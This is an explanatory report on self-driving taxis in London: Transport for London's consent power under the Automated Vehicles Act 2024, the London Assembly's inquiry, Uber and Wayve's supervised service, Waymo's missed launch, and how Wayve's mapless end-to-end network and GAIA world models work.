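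Some dependence on the company is hard to avoid, since no public agency could drive enough miles to test every system from scratch. Lightwood nevertheless promised Parliament that the services' safety would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced". The VCA and DVSA are independent of the companies and can check some claims directly through audits, site visits and spot tests. The DVSA can also carry out random inspections after launch, and the government can revoke the special order or suspend the permit.

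These powers are better suited to catching a badly run service than a hidden software flaw. An inspector can notice that the operations centre is short of staff, but a rare failure to detect a pedestrian might emerge only after a crash or near miss, and the regulator would depend on the company's report and data to understand it. Outside experts could help find gaps in a safety case if they could read it. The department plans to release information from the pilots for public scrutiny, but the guidance contains no commitment to publish safety cases.

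In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that safety claims based on American cities would hold on London's complex roads. Companies can respond with results from their supervised tests in London. The VCA could make its own assessment more convincing by running some of its spot tests on the streets where the cars will operate.

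### Has anyone applied?

No company is publicly known to have applied to run a driverless passenger service in London. On 24 July, techUK (2026), a technology trade association, referred to "pilot applications now under consideration" by TfL. It may have meant the private hire applications for Wayve's supervised service, which TfL approved in August. On 4 September, Popa reported that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. A company could have applied since then without announcing it.

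## Who decides in London, the government or Transport for London?

The government grants the permit for a driverless taxi service, but it cannot grant one for London if Transport for London (TfL) refuses consent. TfL can therefore stop a service from starting, but it has little control over the service afterwards. No company is known to have tested this arrangement, and none had formally applied for a permit by 15 October, according to Wright (2026) in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*.

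### The consent rule

Section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers any service that would need a taxi or private hire licence if a person drove the car. Before granting such a service a permit, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) must get the consent of each licensing authority in whose area the service may carry passengers. For a service that stays within London, the only such authority is TfL. Section 86 gives TfL the same veto over driverless services that resemble London's buses.

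TfL has six weeks to answer, including the day the DVSA makes its written request. If the DVSA asked on Monday 11 January 2027, TfL would have until the end of Sunday 21 February.

| TfL's response within six weeks | Effect |
|---|---|
| It consents | The DVSA may grant the permit, but can still refuse |
| It refuses and gives written reasons | The DVSA cannot grant the permit, and the application ends |
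| It refuses without written reasons | The refusal counts as consent |
| It does not answer | Silence counts as consent |

TfL cannot block a service by ignoring the request, because missing the deadline counts as consent. A smaller authority with few staff could therefore consent by accident.

TfL must accept or refuse an application as it stands. If a company applies to run 200 cars and TfL would accept only 50, TfL must still accept all 200 or refuse them all. The company and TfL therefore need to negotiate any changes before the formal request for consent. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits*, advises them to tell companies at that earlier stage which changes would secure their consent.

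A company has no specific right of appeal against a refusal. The government expects that a company might dispute the decision through TfL's internal procedures, among other routes. The company could presumably also ask a court to rule on whether TfL had acted lawfully, and the written reasons for the refusal would then matter a great deal.

### What TfL may consider

The Act sets no criteria for consent, so TfL has wide discretion. The government suggests that TfL consider where the cars would operate and stop, how many there would be, and which days and hours they would run. TfL may also ask what the cars would do between bookings, including whether they would cruise empty, and whether the service fits local transport and taxi policies.

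TfL does not have to assess whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, which is the responsibility of the DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA). The guidance does not forbid TfL from considering the question, but if TfL refused because it thought a car was unsafe, it would have to explain in writing why it disagreed with the agency that had tested the car. A refusal based on the number of empty cars would be easier to defend.

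The boroughs and the emergency services cannot block the permit, but the DVSA can attach conditions to it in response to their views.

### TfL's policy

In its policy on automated vehicles, TfL (2025) named five outcomes that self-driving services must support:

- a safer road network, without deaths or serious injuries
- more efficient and reliable roads that give priority to walking, cycling and public transport
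- better access to travel for people with accessibility needs
- cleaner air and lower carbon emissions
- security against crime and terrorism, with protection for vulnerable people and for privacy

TfL considered the safety benefits uncertain and thought that reliable evidence could take many years to build up.

The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, said in December 2025 that TfL would base its consent on whether applications supported the Mayor's Transport Strategy, according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. The London Assembly's call for evidence, *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026), lists the strategy's targets of a 10 to 15% reduction in traffic and 80% of trips on foot, by cycle or by public transport.

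A new car service does not obviously meet that condition. A company could argue that its cars would take people to stations or persuade them to give up their own cars. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, the trip moves London away from the 80% target. Depending on how strictly TfL applies the strategy, it could refuse almost any robotaxi service or accept several. TfL has promised companies guidance. In July, TfL sources quoted in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* expected it shortly. By October, TfL had not given a date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee.

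### The warning that no driverless car would comply

TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, told the same committee on 25 March 2026 that self-driving cars would have to meet TfL's private hire requirements and that "no driverless vehicle would comply as it stands" (session listed in Open Council Network, *Greater London Authority Committees*). A month later, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) presented TfL's warning as part of a growing dispute with the government, whose transport secretary was then Heidi Alexander.

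Lord's warning was about private hire licensing. A car operating under the new permit does not legally count as a private hire vehicle, so it does not have to meet those requirements. Lord also told the committee that TfL could refuse a licence to cars that fell short. To block a service under the permit scheme, TfL would instead have to refuse consent, and it would need reasons other than the lack of a private hire licence. The detailed permit regulations did not exist when he spoke, but Parliament had already passed this part of the law in 2024.

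Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, similarly said at the session that he expected TfL to regulate paid services under its existing taxi and private hire scheme, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. TfL licensed Uber and Wayve's supervised cars under that scheme in August, but a company with a permit would not need such a licence.

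Lord's underlying concern was that the Department for Transport would end up with more control over self-driving vehicles than TfL. He also wanted TfL to be able to recover the cost of enforcement. The Act allows ministers to base some permit fees on the government's costs, but Part 5 contains no similar provision for TfL's costs.

In July, TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, told the committee that TfL could not put conditions on a permit it did not issue, and that it had no further role once the cars were on the street. The second statement is slightly overstated, because TfL must consent to any expansion the company requests, and the DVSA must consider TfL's comments before it restricts or withdraws a permit.

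But TfL cannot take action against a permit. If empty cars began to gather outside a hospital after the launch, TfL could enforce ordinary traffic rules on the roads it manages and complain to the DVSA, but it could not suspend the service or reduce the fleet. TfL has asked for a review of the system that would give it more powers, according to Open Council Network's *Transport Committee* (2026), a machine-written summary of the committee's June meeting.

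### The London Assembly's inquiry

The London Assembly is the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor. Its Transport Committee, chaired by Caroline Russell of the Green Party, has members from five parties. The committee can make recommendations but cannot grant or refuse anything. In 2026 it opened an inquiry into what TfL should consider before giving consent.

On 9 June the committee heard from four transport and technology specialists, whom the London Assembly had listed the day before: Jack Stilgoe of University College London, Glenn Lyons of the University of the West of England, the consultant Nick Reed and Thomas Ableman, a former TfL strategy director. Wayve, Waymo and Freenow gave evidence on 24 June, along with disability organisations, the London Cycling Campaign and Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick. TfL gave evidence on 14 July. The London Assembly's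 *Robocabs in London* (2026) names its witnesses as Calderato and Danny Price, TfL's director of regulatory compliance. The committee also spoke to the taxi and private hire trades, the Department for Transport and experts from San Francisco and Oslo.

For the inquiry, YouGov surveyed 1,053 London residents between 12 and 19 June. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that 42% opposed self-driving passenger vehicles and 29% supported them. The difference is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. However, Londoners had no robotaxi service to try at the time, so opinions may change as people use the cars or see them in traffic.

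When TfL licensed the supervised cars in August, the committee had not yet finished its work, but it told the London Assembly press office that it would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation at that stage. The committee still had many questions about how companies would protect passengers.

The London Assembly committee published its report on 12 October, under a press release headed *DfT v TfL* (2026). The evidence it had heard did not persuade it that London should welcome robotaxi services. It doubted the companies' safety claims, partly because of evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. Its other concerns included traffic, drivers' jobs, the lack of wheelchair access and how the cars behave around emergency services.

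The committee also objected that London was deciding whether to accept a type of service the companies had proposed, when it should have started with its transport problems and asked whether the technology could solve any of them. Ableman had given the example of Oslo, where self-driving vehicles serve areas with poor public transport and take people to stations, according to CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*. On 3 December the Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport (London Assembly, *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026).

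### What the committee recommended

The committee's main recommendation on powers was that the government should let TfL issue and withdraw permits and set limits on fleets once the full regulations under the 2024 Act take effect, which is planned for 2027. The committee regards the present scheme as an interim arrangement for small trials.

Until then, TfL's only bargaining power is its consent, so the committee also recommended what TfL should ask for in its guidance. Companies would have to meet strict safety standards, share data and record the miles their cars drive empty. They would also need clear plans for disabled passengers, for people who are assaulted or fall ill on board, and for working with the police and other emergency services. The committee asked for plans to retrain and redeploy drivers who lose their jobs, and Russell urged TfL to seek funding for a fair transition.

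Wright, who supports the committee, points out that it is unclear how far anyone could enforce conditions that TfL negotiates. One solution would be to make them permit conditions, but TfL would still depend on the DVSA to include and enforce them.

Transferring the permit power itself to TfL would be harder. Part 5 makes the transport secretary the authority for taxi-like services in England. Ministers can use regulations to give permit functions to a traffic commissioner, one of the officials who license bus and lorry operators, but Part 5 does not let them give these functions to TfL in the same way. The committee's proposal would therefore probably require a change to the Act, and there is little time to make one by 2027. Fleet limits could come sooner because the government can already restrict a service through permit conditions.

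### The Mayor and the government

Khan was also lobbying for more powers and had raised the possibility of a cap, according to a Guardian report relayed by EconoTimes on 1 November. He mentioned congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. The newspaper gave no figure for the cap and no timetable.

The government is not known to have replied publicly to the committee's October report. Its last detailed answer came on 23 June, when Connick, of the Department for Transport, wrote that there were no plans to change TfL's role, although the department would keep the system under review as services grew. In July, a department spokesperson said that Parliament had fully scrutinised the consent requirement before it became law.

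A change of government may have improved the committee's chances. Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic about robotaxis, but Wright said Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace. He also thought the committee's argument should appeal to Burnham, who supports devolution. This is one commentator's reading, and no minister is known to have promised TfL anything.

### Which decisions should be local?

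The case for national control rests on consistency and expertise. Connick gave these as key reasons for the Law Commissions' recommendation, which Parliament followed in the 2024 Act. If each city set its own safety standard, a company would have to prove the same software safe in each one, and few councils have staff who could judge the evidence. BusinessLDN (2026), a business group, also asked the inquiry for a clear and predictable route to market, which a veto without published criteria does not provide.

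This is a good argument for testing the cars nationally, because a system that fails to notice cyclists is dangerous in Leeds as well as in London. It is a weaker argument for letting the DVSA decide how many cars should wait near King's Cross station, since the agency has no special knowledge of that. National rules already govern the approval of ordinary private hire cars, while TfL licenses their use for hire. A similar division for robotaxis would leave the VCA in charge of testing and give TfL control of permits.

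Supporters of local control also point to how much of London's transport TfL already manages. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London's robocabs?* lists its buses, main roads and traffic signals, all of which robotaxis would affect. Wolmar (2026), a long-standing sceptic of the technology, bases his argument in *London is the big test for driverless cars* on democratic accountability, and objects to central government setting the timetable for London. The companies could reply that TfL would be regulating a competitor, since robotaxis may take passengers from its buses and trains.

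Under section 85 of the present law, a company with a permit for another city would need TfL's consent to carry passengers in London. Private hire law does not protect London in this way, so minicabs licensed elsewhere can work there without necessarily meeting TfL's standards. Lord feared that self-driving cars might do the same.

TfL's consent is needed only for services that carry passengers. Lord confirmed that companies could use self-driving vehicles to deliver food or shopping without it. A driverless delivery van would still need the government's exemption and recognition, but not the passenger permit that requires TfL's consent. A company with a permit for Watford could also park or charge its empty cars in London without asking TfL.

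Companies also do not need consent from TfL or the government to test cars with safety drivers, although the committee wrote that the government gives permission for these tests. TfL only encourages companies to tell it about their trials. Giving TfL the power to issue permits would not give it control over these tests or over deliveries, because the permits cover only passenger services.

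## Why does London's first robotaxi service still carry a driver?

Uber and Wayve's robotaxis carry a safety driver because they run under private hire licences from Transport for London (TfL), and private hire law requires a licensed person at the wheel. The companies chose this legal route, and nobody had a permit to run a driverless service when they opened theirs on 3 September 2026.

### What passengers get

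Riders cannot order one of these cars directly, but Uber may offer one, if available, to anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Electric. A rider who declines gets an ordinary car with a driver, The Irish Times reported. Riders can improve their chances by opting in through the app's settings (Uber, 2026). About 100,000 people had registered interest by early August, and more than 140,000 had signed up by the launch.

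The ride costs no more than an ordinary trip of the same type, and the app shows the fare in advance. According to Ingham (2026), in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, the cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with camera pods on the roof and mirrors, and small radar units. Passengers unlock the doors with the app and start the trip on a screen, which also shows the car's planned route.

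At launch, passengers could travel anywhere in London except to or from the airports, according to Wayve (2026). A supervised service can cover such a large area because the safety driver can take over on any street the software cannot handle. The size of the area is therefore weak evidence of where the cars could drive alone. A driverless service would not have that help, so the first one may well cover less of the city.

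Reports differ on the number of cars. TfL licensed up to 15, and The Irish Times reported a fleet of that size. *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (Sandle, 2026) reported fewer than 20. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) counted 12 at launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. These figures are compatible if the companies started with 12 of the 15 cars they could use.

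Most people who signed up will wait a long time. If 15 cars each made 20 trips a day, they would need about 15 months to give 140,000 people one ride each, and TfL approved the service for only a year.

### What the safety driver does

Popa explained that the safety driver, a trained private hire driver licensed by TfL, watches the road and is legally responsible for the car throughout the journey.

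Reports from the week of the launch differ on where the drivers kept their hands. The Irish Times described a driver whose hands rested on his lap through pedestrian crossings and roadworks, while an Associated Press photograph published by BNN Bloomberg shows one with his hands ready to intervene. Hand position could affect how quickly a driver reacts, but a few demonstration rides don't show what drivers usually do.

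### Two legal routes

For a private hire trip in London, the same authority must license the operator that takes the booking, the driver and the vehicle. Ingham calls this the "triple lock". Software cannot hold a driver's licence, so a car with an empty driving seat cannot meet the driver requirement.

TfL issued the last of the licences, those for the cars, in early August. According to Uber, the cars had passed inspections against TfL's rules, including those on safety. In the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), Caroline Russell, who chairs the committee, described the decision as approval for up to 15 vehicles "on a trial basis for a year". The year should end around August 2027, when the government plans to be bringing the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act into force.

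TfL's spring warning about licensing standards, which Stonham reported, concerned driverless vehicles, so the approval does not contradict it. With a licensed driver, a Mach-E is closer to an ordinary private hire car with extra equipment. Under its stated policy, TfL must approve modifications to a licensed vehicle and be assured that they add no risk to the public, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. TfL has not explained publicly how it applied this test to software that steers the car.

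The other route is the national permit for automated passenger services, which the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) grants.

| | Private hire licences | National permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | TfL | The DVSA, with TfL's consent |
| Person in the driving seat | Always | Not needed if the car is officially listed as self-driving |
| Responsibility for the driving | The safety driver | No driver on board to hold responsible |
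| Length of the first approval | One year for Wayve's cars | About 12 to 18 months |
| Paid service in London by early December 2026 | Uber and Wayve's, since 3 September | None |

TfL's decision to license the cars as private hire vehicles caused some debate in the taxi trade because earlier proposals had suggested a dedicated permit scheme, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL robocab trial gains cautious backing*. The permit is still the only practical way for Uber and Wayve to remove the driver. Their private hire licences do not count towards it, but the companies could use what they learn from the supervised trips as evidence.

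### Why start with the older route?

Popa said the driver was there for legal rather than technical reasons. The licences do require a driver, but this does not explain why the companies applied for that kind of licence. In June, before TfL had approved anything, Wayve said it would start with an operator behind the wheel as part of a "phased introduction", according to *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*. Wayve gave no date for removing the operator. A company that plans to use a safety driver has little reason to seek a permit designed for services without one.

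The older route was also faster. TfL already licenses tens of thousands of private hire cars, and a company using this route does not need an exemption from vehicle rules, a place on the list of self-driving vehicles or a full assessment of its safety case. Even so, the companies waited about two months for their vehicle licences after Kaity Fischer, a Wayve vice president, said in June that they were ready and needed only "a couple last approvals".

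Uber also hopes the supervised service will win people over. Its head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said in Sandle's Reuters report that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government". Wendy Lee, Uber's head of product, described "a phased deployment" that would start small, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at Warwick, also supports a gradual approach, saying in the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026) that nobody should simply arrive in London and deploy the technology.

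The disadvantage is cost, because each car has both a driver and the equipment meant to replace one, yet the passenger pays no more than for an ordinary Uber. This makes sense as an investment in a later driverless service, but it would make little sense as a long-term business. Leggett (2026), in *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London*, reported that Uber and Wayve's partnership covers twelve markets and that they will later add Nissan Leaf cars, starting in Tokyo.

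### Waymo's missed target

The supervised service opened in the month when Waymo had planned to launch a driverless one. Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy for the UK and Europe, also gave a looser target of the fourth quarter of 2026 in The Independent's *Waymo reveals date for London driverless taxi launch*.

Waymo did not launch in London in September. At the start of the month, it was still testing there without passengers, according to The Irish Times. It had stopped repeating the September date by May, and there is no public record of it setting a new one.

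By early December, even the fourth quarter looked out of reach. Unless the DVSA asked for TfL's consent by 20 November, TfL's six-week deadline falls in 2027. TfL could answer sooner, but there is no sign that it has received a request.

### Why did no driverless service open?

The target was missed while companies were still preparing their evidence and talking to officials. None had formally applied for a permit by mid-October, so slow permit decisions cannot explain the delay.

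The timetable was short. Permit applications opened on 22 May. If TfL took its full six weeks to consider consent, the DVSA would have had to request it by 19 August for a driverless service to open on 30 September. That left less than 13 weeks for a company to apply and for officials to examine enough of its evidence to make the request. A company could have started preparing in March, when the official guidance became available, but nobody had been through the process before. After Waymo announced its plans, Jonathan Smart, a partner at the law firm Shoosmiths, told the Law Gazette that 2027 was more realistic. Analysts cited by The Irish Times in September thought a wider rollout might not come until 2027 or 2028.

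TfL is blamed most often, because its promised guidance on consent had still not appeared by October, as the London Assembly Transport Committee noted. In July, techUK, whose members include self-driving companies, publicly asked TfL and the Mayor to set out their expectations as early as possible. The claim that TfL refused to produce the guidance comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times, as Kersley reported. Sandle also listed delays at TfL among the remaining barriers, but did not say who had identified them.

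Kersley found a more complicated explanation that included infighting at TfL, based partly on interviews with people he described only as current and former TfL insiders. The insiders may well be right, since officials could easily disagree about a service that might compete with TfL's buses. But without names or documents, readers cannot tell how serious the disagreement was, or whether it delayed the guidance by a week or by months. TfL said publicly that it was "actively engaging with government", and the Department for Transport said that the two were working closely together.

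Companies could legally apply without the guidance, but they would have risked refusal on grounds they could not predict. Waiting for it was sensible for a company that expected to operate in London for years.

Kersley's third explanation was a Green Party power struggle at City Hall. Russell, a Green member of the Assembly, publicly called the strength of opposition in her committee's survey of Londoners "concerning", according to the London Assembly. There is no public evidence that the committee made TfL delay. TfL may have preferred to wait for its October report, but that is a guess.

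National politics had also become less predictable. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not taken a public position on robotaxis by September. Shihao Fu, an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx, told The Irish Times that politics could slow deployment "even if the technology is ready", and pointed to the more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers in London.

The technology may not have been ready. Waymo began its autonomous tests in London only in April, five months before its target. Wayve has trained its system on the city's streets since 2018, yet its chief executive, Alex Kendall, declined to estimate when regulators would allow a wider rollout. Phil Farrelly, a black cab driver, told The Irish Times that two autonomous cars facing each other had blocked a one-lane road near Tower Bridge in August, holding up traffic until their safety drivers took over. This is one account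 from a competitor, who did not say whose cars they were.

*Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Waymo also had technical setbacks abroad. In November, it temporarily took its driverless cars off motorways across the United States after a series of incidents. This need not delay a service on London's ordinary streets, where speeds are much lower, but it means that the company with the most driverless experience was still finding conditions its cars could not handle well enough.

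The short timetable and TfL's missing guidance are the best-documented causes. Unfinished technology probably contributed too, since a company with a complete safety case had a strong incentive to be first. If TfL publishes its guidance and several companies apply within weeks, the lack of guidance was probably what held them back, but if they still wait, it is more likely that their evidence was not ready.

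### What has happened since the launch?

Neither the companies nor TfL is known to have published figures for trips, takeovers by safety drivers or complaints. Uber said at the launch that the fleet would grow with demand, readiness and regulation, but it gave no target, and no expansion beyond the 15 licensed cars has been announced. There is no public record of a permit application or grant between October and early December, or of a date for removing the safety drivers.

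The lack of figures on how often the safety drivers take over matters most, because a clean crash record would so far be weak evidence of safety. If all 15 cars had driven 100 miles a day from the launch until early December, they would have covered about 140,000 miles. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, an equally safe fleet would have an 87% chance of having none over that distance, and a fleet five times as dangerous would still have about a 50% chance. The safety drivers also prevent some of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause.

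Takeovers are more frequent than crashes and could reveal a problem sooner if the companies recorded the reason for each one, since a driver may take over only to let a passenger out at a better spot. The 24-hour reporting rules for driverless services do not cover private hire cars with a safety driver. TfL told The Irish Times that it would "closely monitor" the robotaxis and act immediately if passengers' safety was at risk, but Londoners cannot yet check how often the drivers have taken over.

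## How does Wayve's car drive without a detailed map?

Wayve's car works out the layout of a street from its cameras and radar as it drives, so it does not need a detailed map. One large neural network, which Wayve trained on recordings of real driving, turns the sensor data into a path for the car. This design should make it quicker to move the system to new cities and makes of car, but it also makes the car's actions harder to explain and rare mistakes harder to rule out.

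### From sensors to a path

In CleanTechnica's *Wayve & Uber Can Now Deploy Robotaxis in London* (2026), the companies say the London cars have surround cameras and radar, but don't mention lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in the dark, but only the cameras can detect details such as the colour of a traffic light. After a test ride in Germany in the same model of car, Driving Vision News (2026) described a compact rack of Nvidia-based computer modules under the boot floor. Wayve claims to have cut the cost of its sensors to between $1,000 and $2,000 a car, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. Estimates for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars start at around $30,000.

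Many older self-driving systems divide the work into three stages. Perception software finds and labels the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where they will go, and planning software chooses a path, often using rules that programmers wrote. Engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next, but each handover can lose information. For example, if the perception software passes on only a cyclist's position and speed, the planning software cannot use the fact that she has just looked over her shoulder.

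Wayve uses end-to-end learning, in which engineers train everything between the sensors and the path as a single network. The network's layers turn the latest sensor data into long lists of numbers that represent the scene, and the last layers turn those numbers into a path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes some end-to-end networks that output steering and acceleration commands instead. Either way, training adjusts every layer, including those that process the raw images, to reduce the error in the final output. The network can therefore use the cyclist's glance if that improves the path, even though nobody programmed it to look for glances.

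### What "mapless" means

A high-definition map records the position of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres. A car can use it to find where to stop at a junction even if a lorry is hiding the line. But a company has to survey every street before it can start a service, and then keep the map up to date. Wayve's car doesn't use such a map. It still needs route directions, such as to turn left at the next junction, like those a human driver gets from a satnav.

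The car may still have learned a lot about London. Wayve has tested there since 2018, so its recordings probably include many of the streets its robotaxis now use. This makes a good drive through Camden weak evidence of how the car would perform in an unfamiliar city. A driverless passenger permit would also limit Wayve's cars to named areas, although the company says its approach goes beyond "geofenced domains", meaning fixed operating areas.

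### How the network learns

Training starts with imitation. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Chan that the system had learned from millions of hours of data. The network sees what the cameras recorded at one moment and predicts a path, which the training software compares with the path the human driver took. In its simplest form, the objective is to make this sum as small as possible, on average, over all the recordings:

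error = (distance between the two paths after 1 second)² + (distance after 2 seconds)² + (distance after 3 seconds)²

If the paths are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres apart, the error is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.35. The software then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and moves on to other examples. A practical system needs a more complicated objective. For instance, if half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average error would go straight into it.

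Imitation also gives the network few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because good drivers rarely make errors such as drifting towards the kerb. The network may therefore handle its own small errors badly, and they can build up. Developers can add recordings of safety drivers correcting the car, or train the network in simulation, where its actions affect what happens next.

*X-World 1.6* (2026), a paper about another developer's simulator, explains how this practice can work. The driving network receives simulated camera images and outputs a path, the simulator moves the car, and a second network generates the next images. In the public research method the paper describes, the driving network is rewarded for safety, progress, comfort and staying centred, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Wayve also uses simulation, but it may not use this method.

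### A cyclist, a parked van and a bus

Suppose a Wayve car is driving along a narrow London street at 20 mph, or about 9 metres a second. The back of a parked van is 25 metres ahead. A cyclist 10 metres short of the van is riding towards it at 5 metres a second. A bus 35 metres beyond the van is approaching at 20 mph.

If the car kept its speed, it would reach the van in just under three seconds. By then the cyclist would have swerved out alongside the van, about four metres in front of the car, and the bus would be only ten metres away. Slowing down early would be much better. Two seconds of gentle braking would slow the car to the cyclist's speed and leave about 11 metres between them. The car could then let the bus through before passing the van.

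To choose this path, the network must in effect infer that the van is parked, not waiting in traffic. It must also infer that the cyclist will move out, although she is still riding straight, and that the bus will leave too little room for the car. In a system with separate stages, a programmer might write a rule to give way if an oncoming vehicle will arrive within four seconds. That rule would need exceptions, such as for a bus that has stopped to let the car through. Nobody at Wayve has to write the rule or its exceptions, because the network can learn from recordings of people who slowed down in similar places.

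The network could also learn to respond to the wrong thing in those recordings. If most of the drivers slowed down when a bus was coming, it might respond to the bus and ignore the cyclist. It would then drive well in this street only when a bus was coming. An engineer could look for this mistake by testing the same scene without the bus, but could not find it by reading the code, because no line of the code deals with buses or cyclists.

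### Wayve's world models

Wayve can generate such variations with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop and can show the result as video. Generated scenes are useful because dangerous events are rare on real roads. According to Automotive World, when Wayve launched GAIA-2, its second world model, it cited American figures of about one crash every 535,000 miles, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree. At those rates, a fleet would drive more than 800 million miles for each collision with a tree.

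*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that converts video, text and the car's actions into discrete units called tokens. The model learns to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next piece of a sentence. Wayve also built a tool called PRISM-1 to reconstruct real scenes for its simulator, according to Startups Magazine.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8.4 billion parameters that can generate up to five matching camera views at once. The researchers trained it on about 25 million two-second clips, nearly 14,000 hours of video, from Britain, the United States and Germany. Users can specify the weather, the road layout, the car's speed and steering, and the positions of other road users. An engineer could use these controls to move the bus in the example or add rain.

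GAIA-2 first compresses the video. It turns 24 frames from one camera, which contain about 31 million numbers, into about 81,000. During training, the software mixes these compressed numbers with random noise, and the model learns how to get back to the original. If x is a true value, n is noise and t is a number between 0 and 1, the model sees the mixture

t × x + (1 − t) × n

and has to predict the difference x − n. The training objective is to minimise the squared error in that prediction. For example, if x is 0.8, n is −0.2 and t is 0.25, the model sees 0.05, and the right answer is 1.0. Adding the remaining three-quarters of that difference to 0.05 gives 0.8, the true value. To generate a new scene, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by the user's instructions.

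Russell and colleagues kept some areas out of the training data, so that they could evaluate the model on places it had not seen. They used 1,024 generated samples to measure three things:

| What they measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Realism of the images | Statistical difference between generated and real images |
| Realism of the movement | Difference between the ways that tracked points move in generated and real videos |
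| Accuracy in placing road users | Overlap between the requested position and the object in the video |

All these measures improved during training, indicating that the videos became more realistic and followed instructions better, although the small sample made the results noisy. The measures do not test whether a car drives better after training on the videos, which the survey *World Models* (2026) calls a key open question for driving models in general.

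Two GAIA-2 demonstrations show why realism is not enough for testing. When the researchers specified only that the car should pull away from a standstill, the model generated a British traffic light turning green. Drivers usually pull away on green, but a test of whether a car jumps red lights needs the light to stay red. Engineers can avoid this by specifying the state of the light. Other people's reactions are harder to check. When the researchers steered the simulated car into oncoming traffic, an oncoming vehicle swerved out of the way, which a real driver might not manage. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), many developers claim that their driving models can answer such "what if" questions, and some offer videos of unusual manoeuvres as evidence.

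GAIA-2 was also poorly suited to interactive practice, in which the scene must respond to each of the driving network's actions. *ZYT-World* (2026), a paper about a competing model, classifies GAIA-2 as generating a full clip at a time. Wayve could extend a video by generating overlapping clips, but the driving network might have to wait for a clip to end before its next action affected the scene.

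In December 2025, Wayve launched GAIA-3, designed mainly for testing. It has 15 billion parameters and about ten times as much training data as its predecessor, according to EVMagz. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that it cut the number of rejected synthetic tests fivefold. Wayve also said that results in the simulated tests mirrored real driving, which matters more than the model's size if Wayve wants to use the tests in its safety case. *BirdDreams* (2026) cites a later Wayve post about GAIA-4.

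### Does it work in new cities and cars?

Wayve's early results suggest that the network needs relatively little local data. After the company began testing in the United States in October 2024, it collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks. After training on this data, the system approached its British performance, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In another test, 100 hours of data from a new type of vehicle improved performance eightfold, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. The importance of that improvement depends on the starting point, since a car that had needed help every two miles would still need it every 16.

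In a larger test, Wayve drove one model in 90 cities in 90 days, with safety drivers and no retraining. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that 62% of the cities were new to its test fleet. However, Wayve had some data from partners for most of these new cities. Only about 13 of the 90 cities (14%) had no earlier data, and the drives there are the strongest evidence that the car can drive in unfamiliar places.

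By June 2025, the tour had lasted more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve's written account gives no figure for how often the safety drivers took over. If the cars averaged 25 mph, they covered about 250,000 miles, which is less than half the distance between crashes in the American figures above. The tour could show that the car copes with Alpine hairpins and narrow streets in Yokohama, but it was too short to show that serious mistakes are rare enough to remove the driver. By February 2026, Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities without tuning the system for any of them, according to its announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The number of cities is evidence that the system can drive in many places, but regulators also need to know how often it fails in each one.

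Like Nissan, Mercedes-Benz is adopting the system. It signed a production agreement in September to put the technology in cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Such deals show commercial confidence, but they do not show that the cars could carry passengers without a driver.

### Can anyone show why the car acted?

In February, Chan took a three-mile demonstration ride in North London. The ride was smooth except when a traffic light changed and the car braked firmly enough to jolt the passengers. In a system with separate stages, an engineer could check when the perception software detected the change and when the planner responded. An end-to-end network has no record of these steps unless its developers add one. They can see the input images and the output path, but the values the network computes in between aren't labeled.

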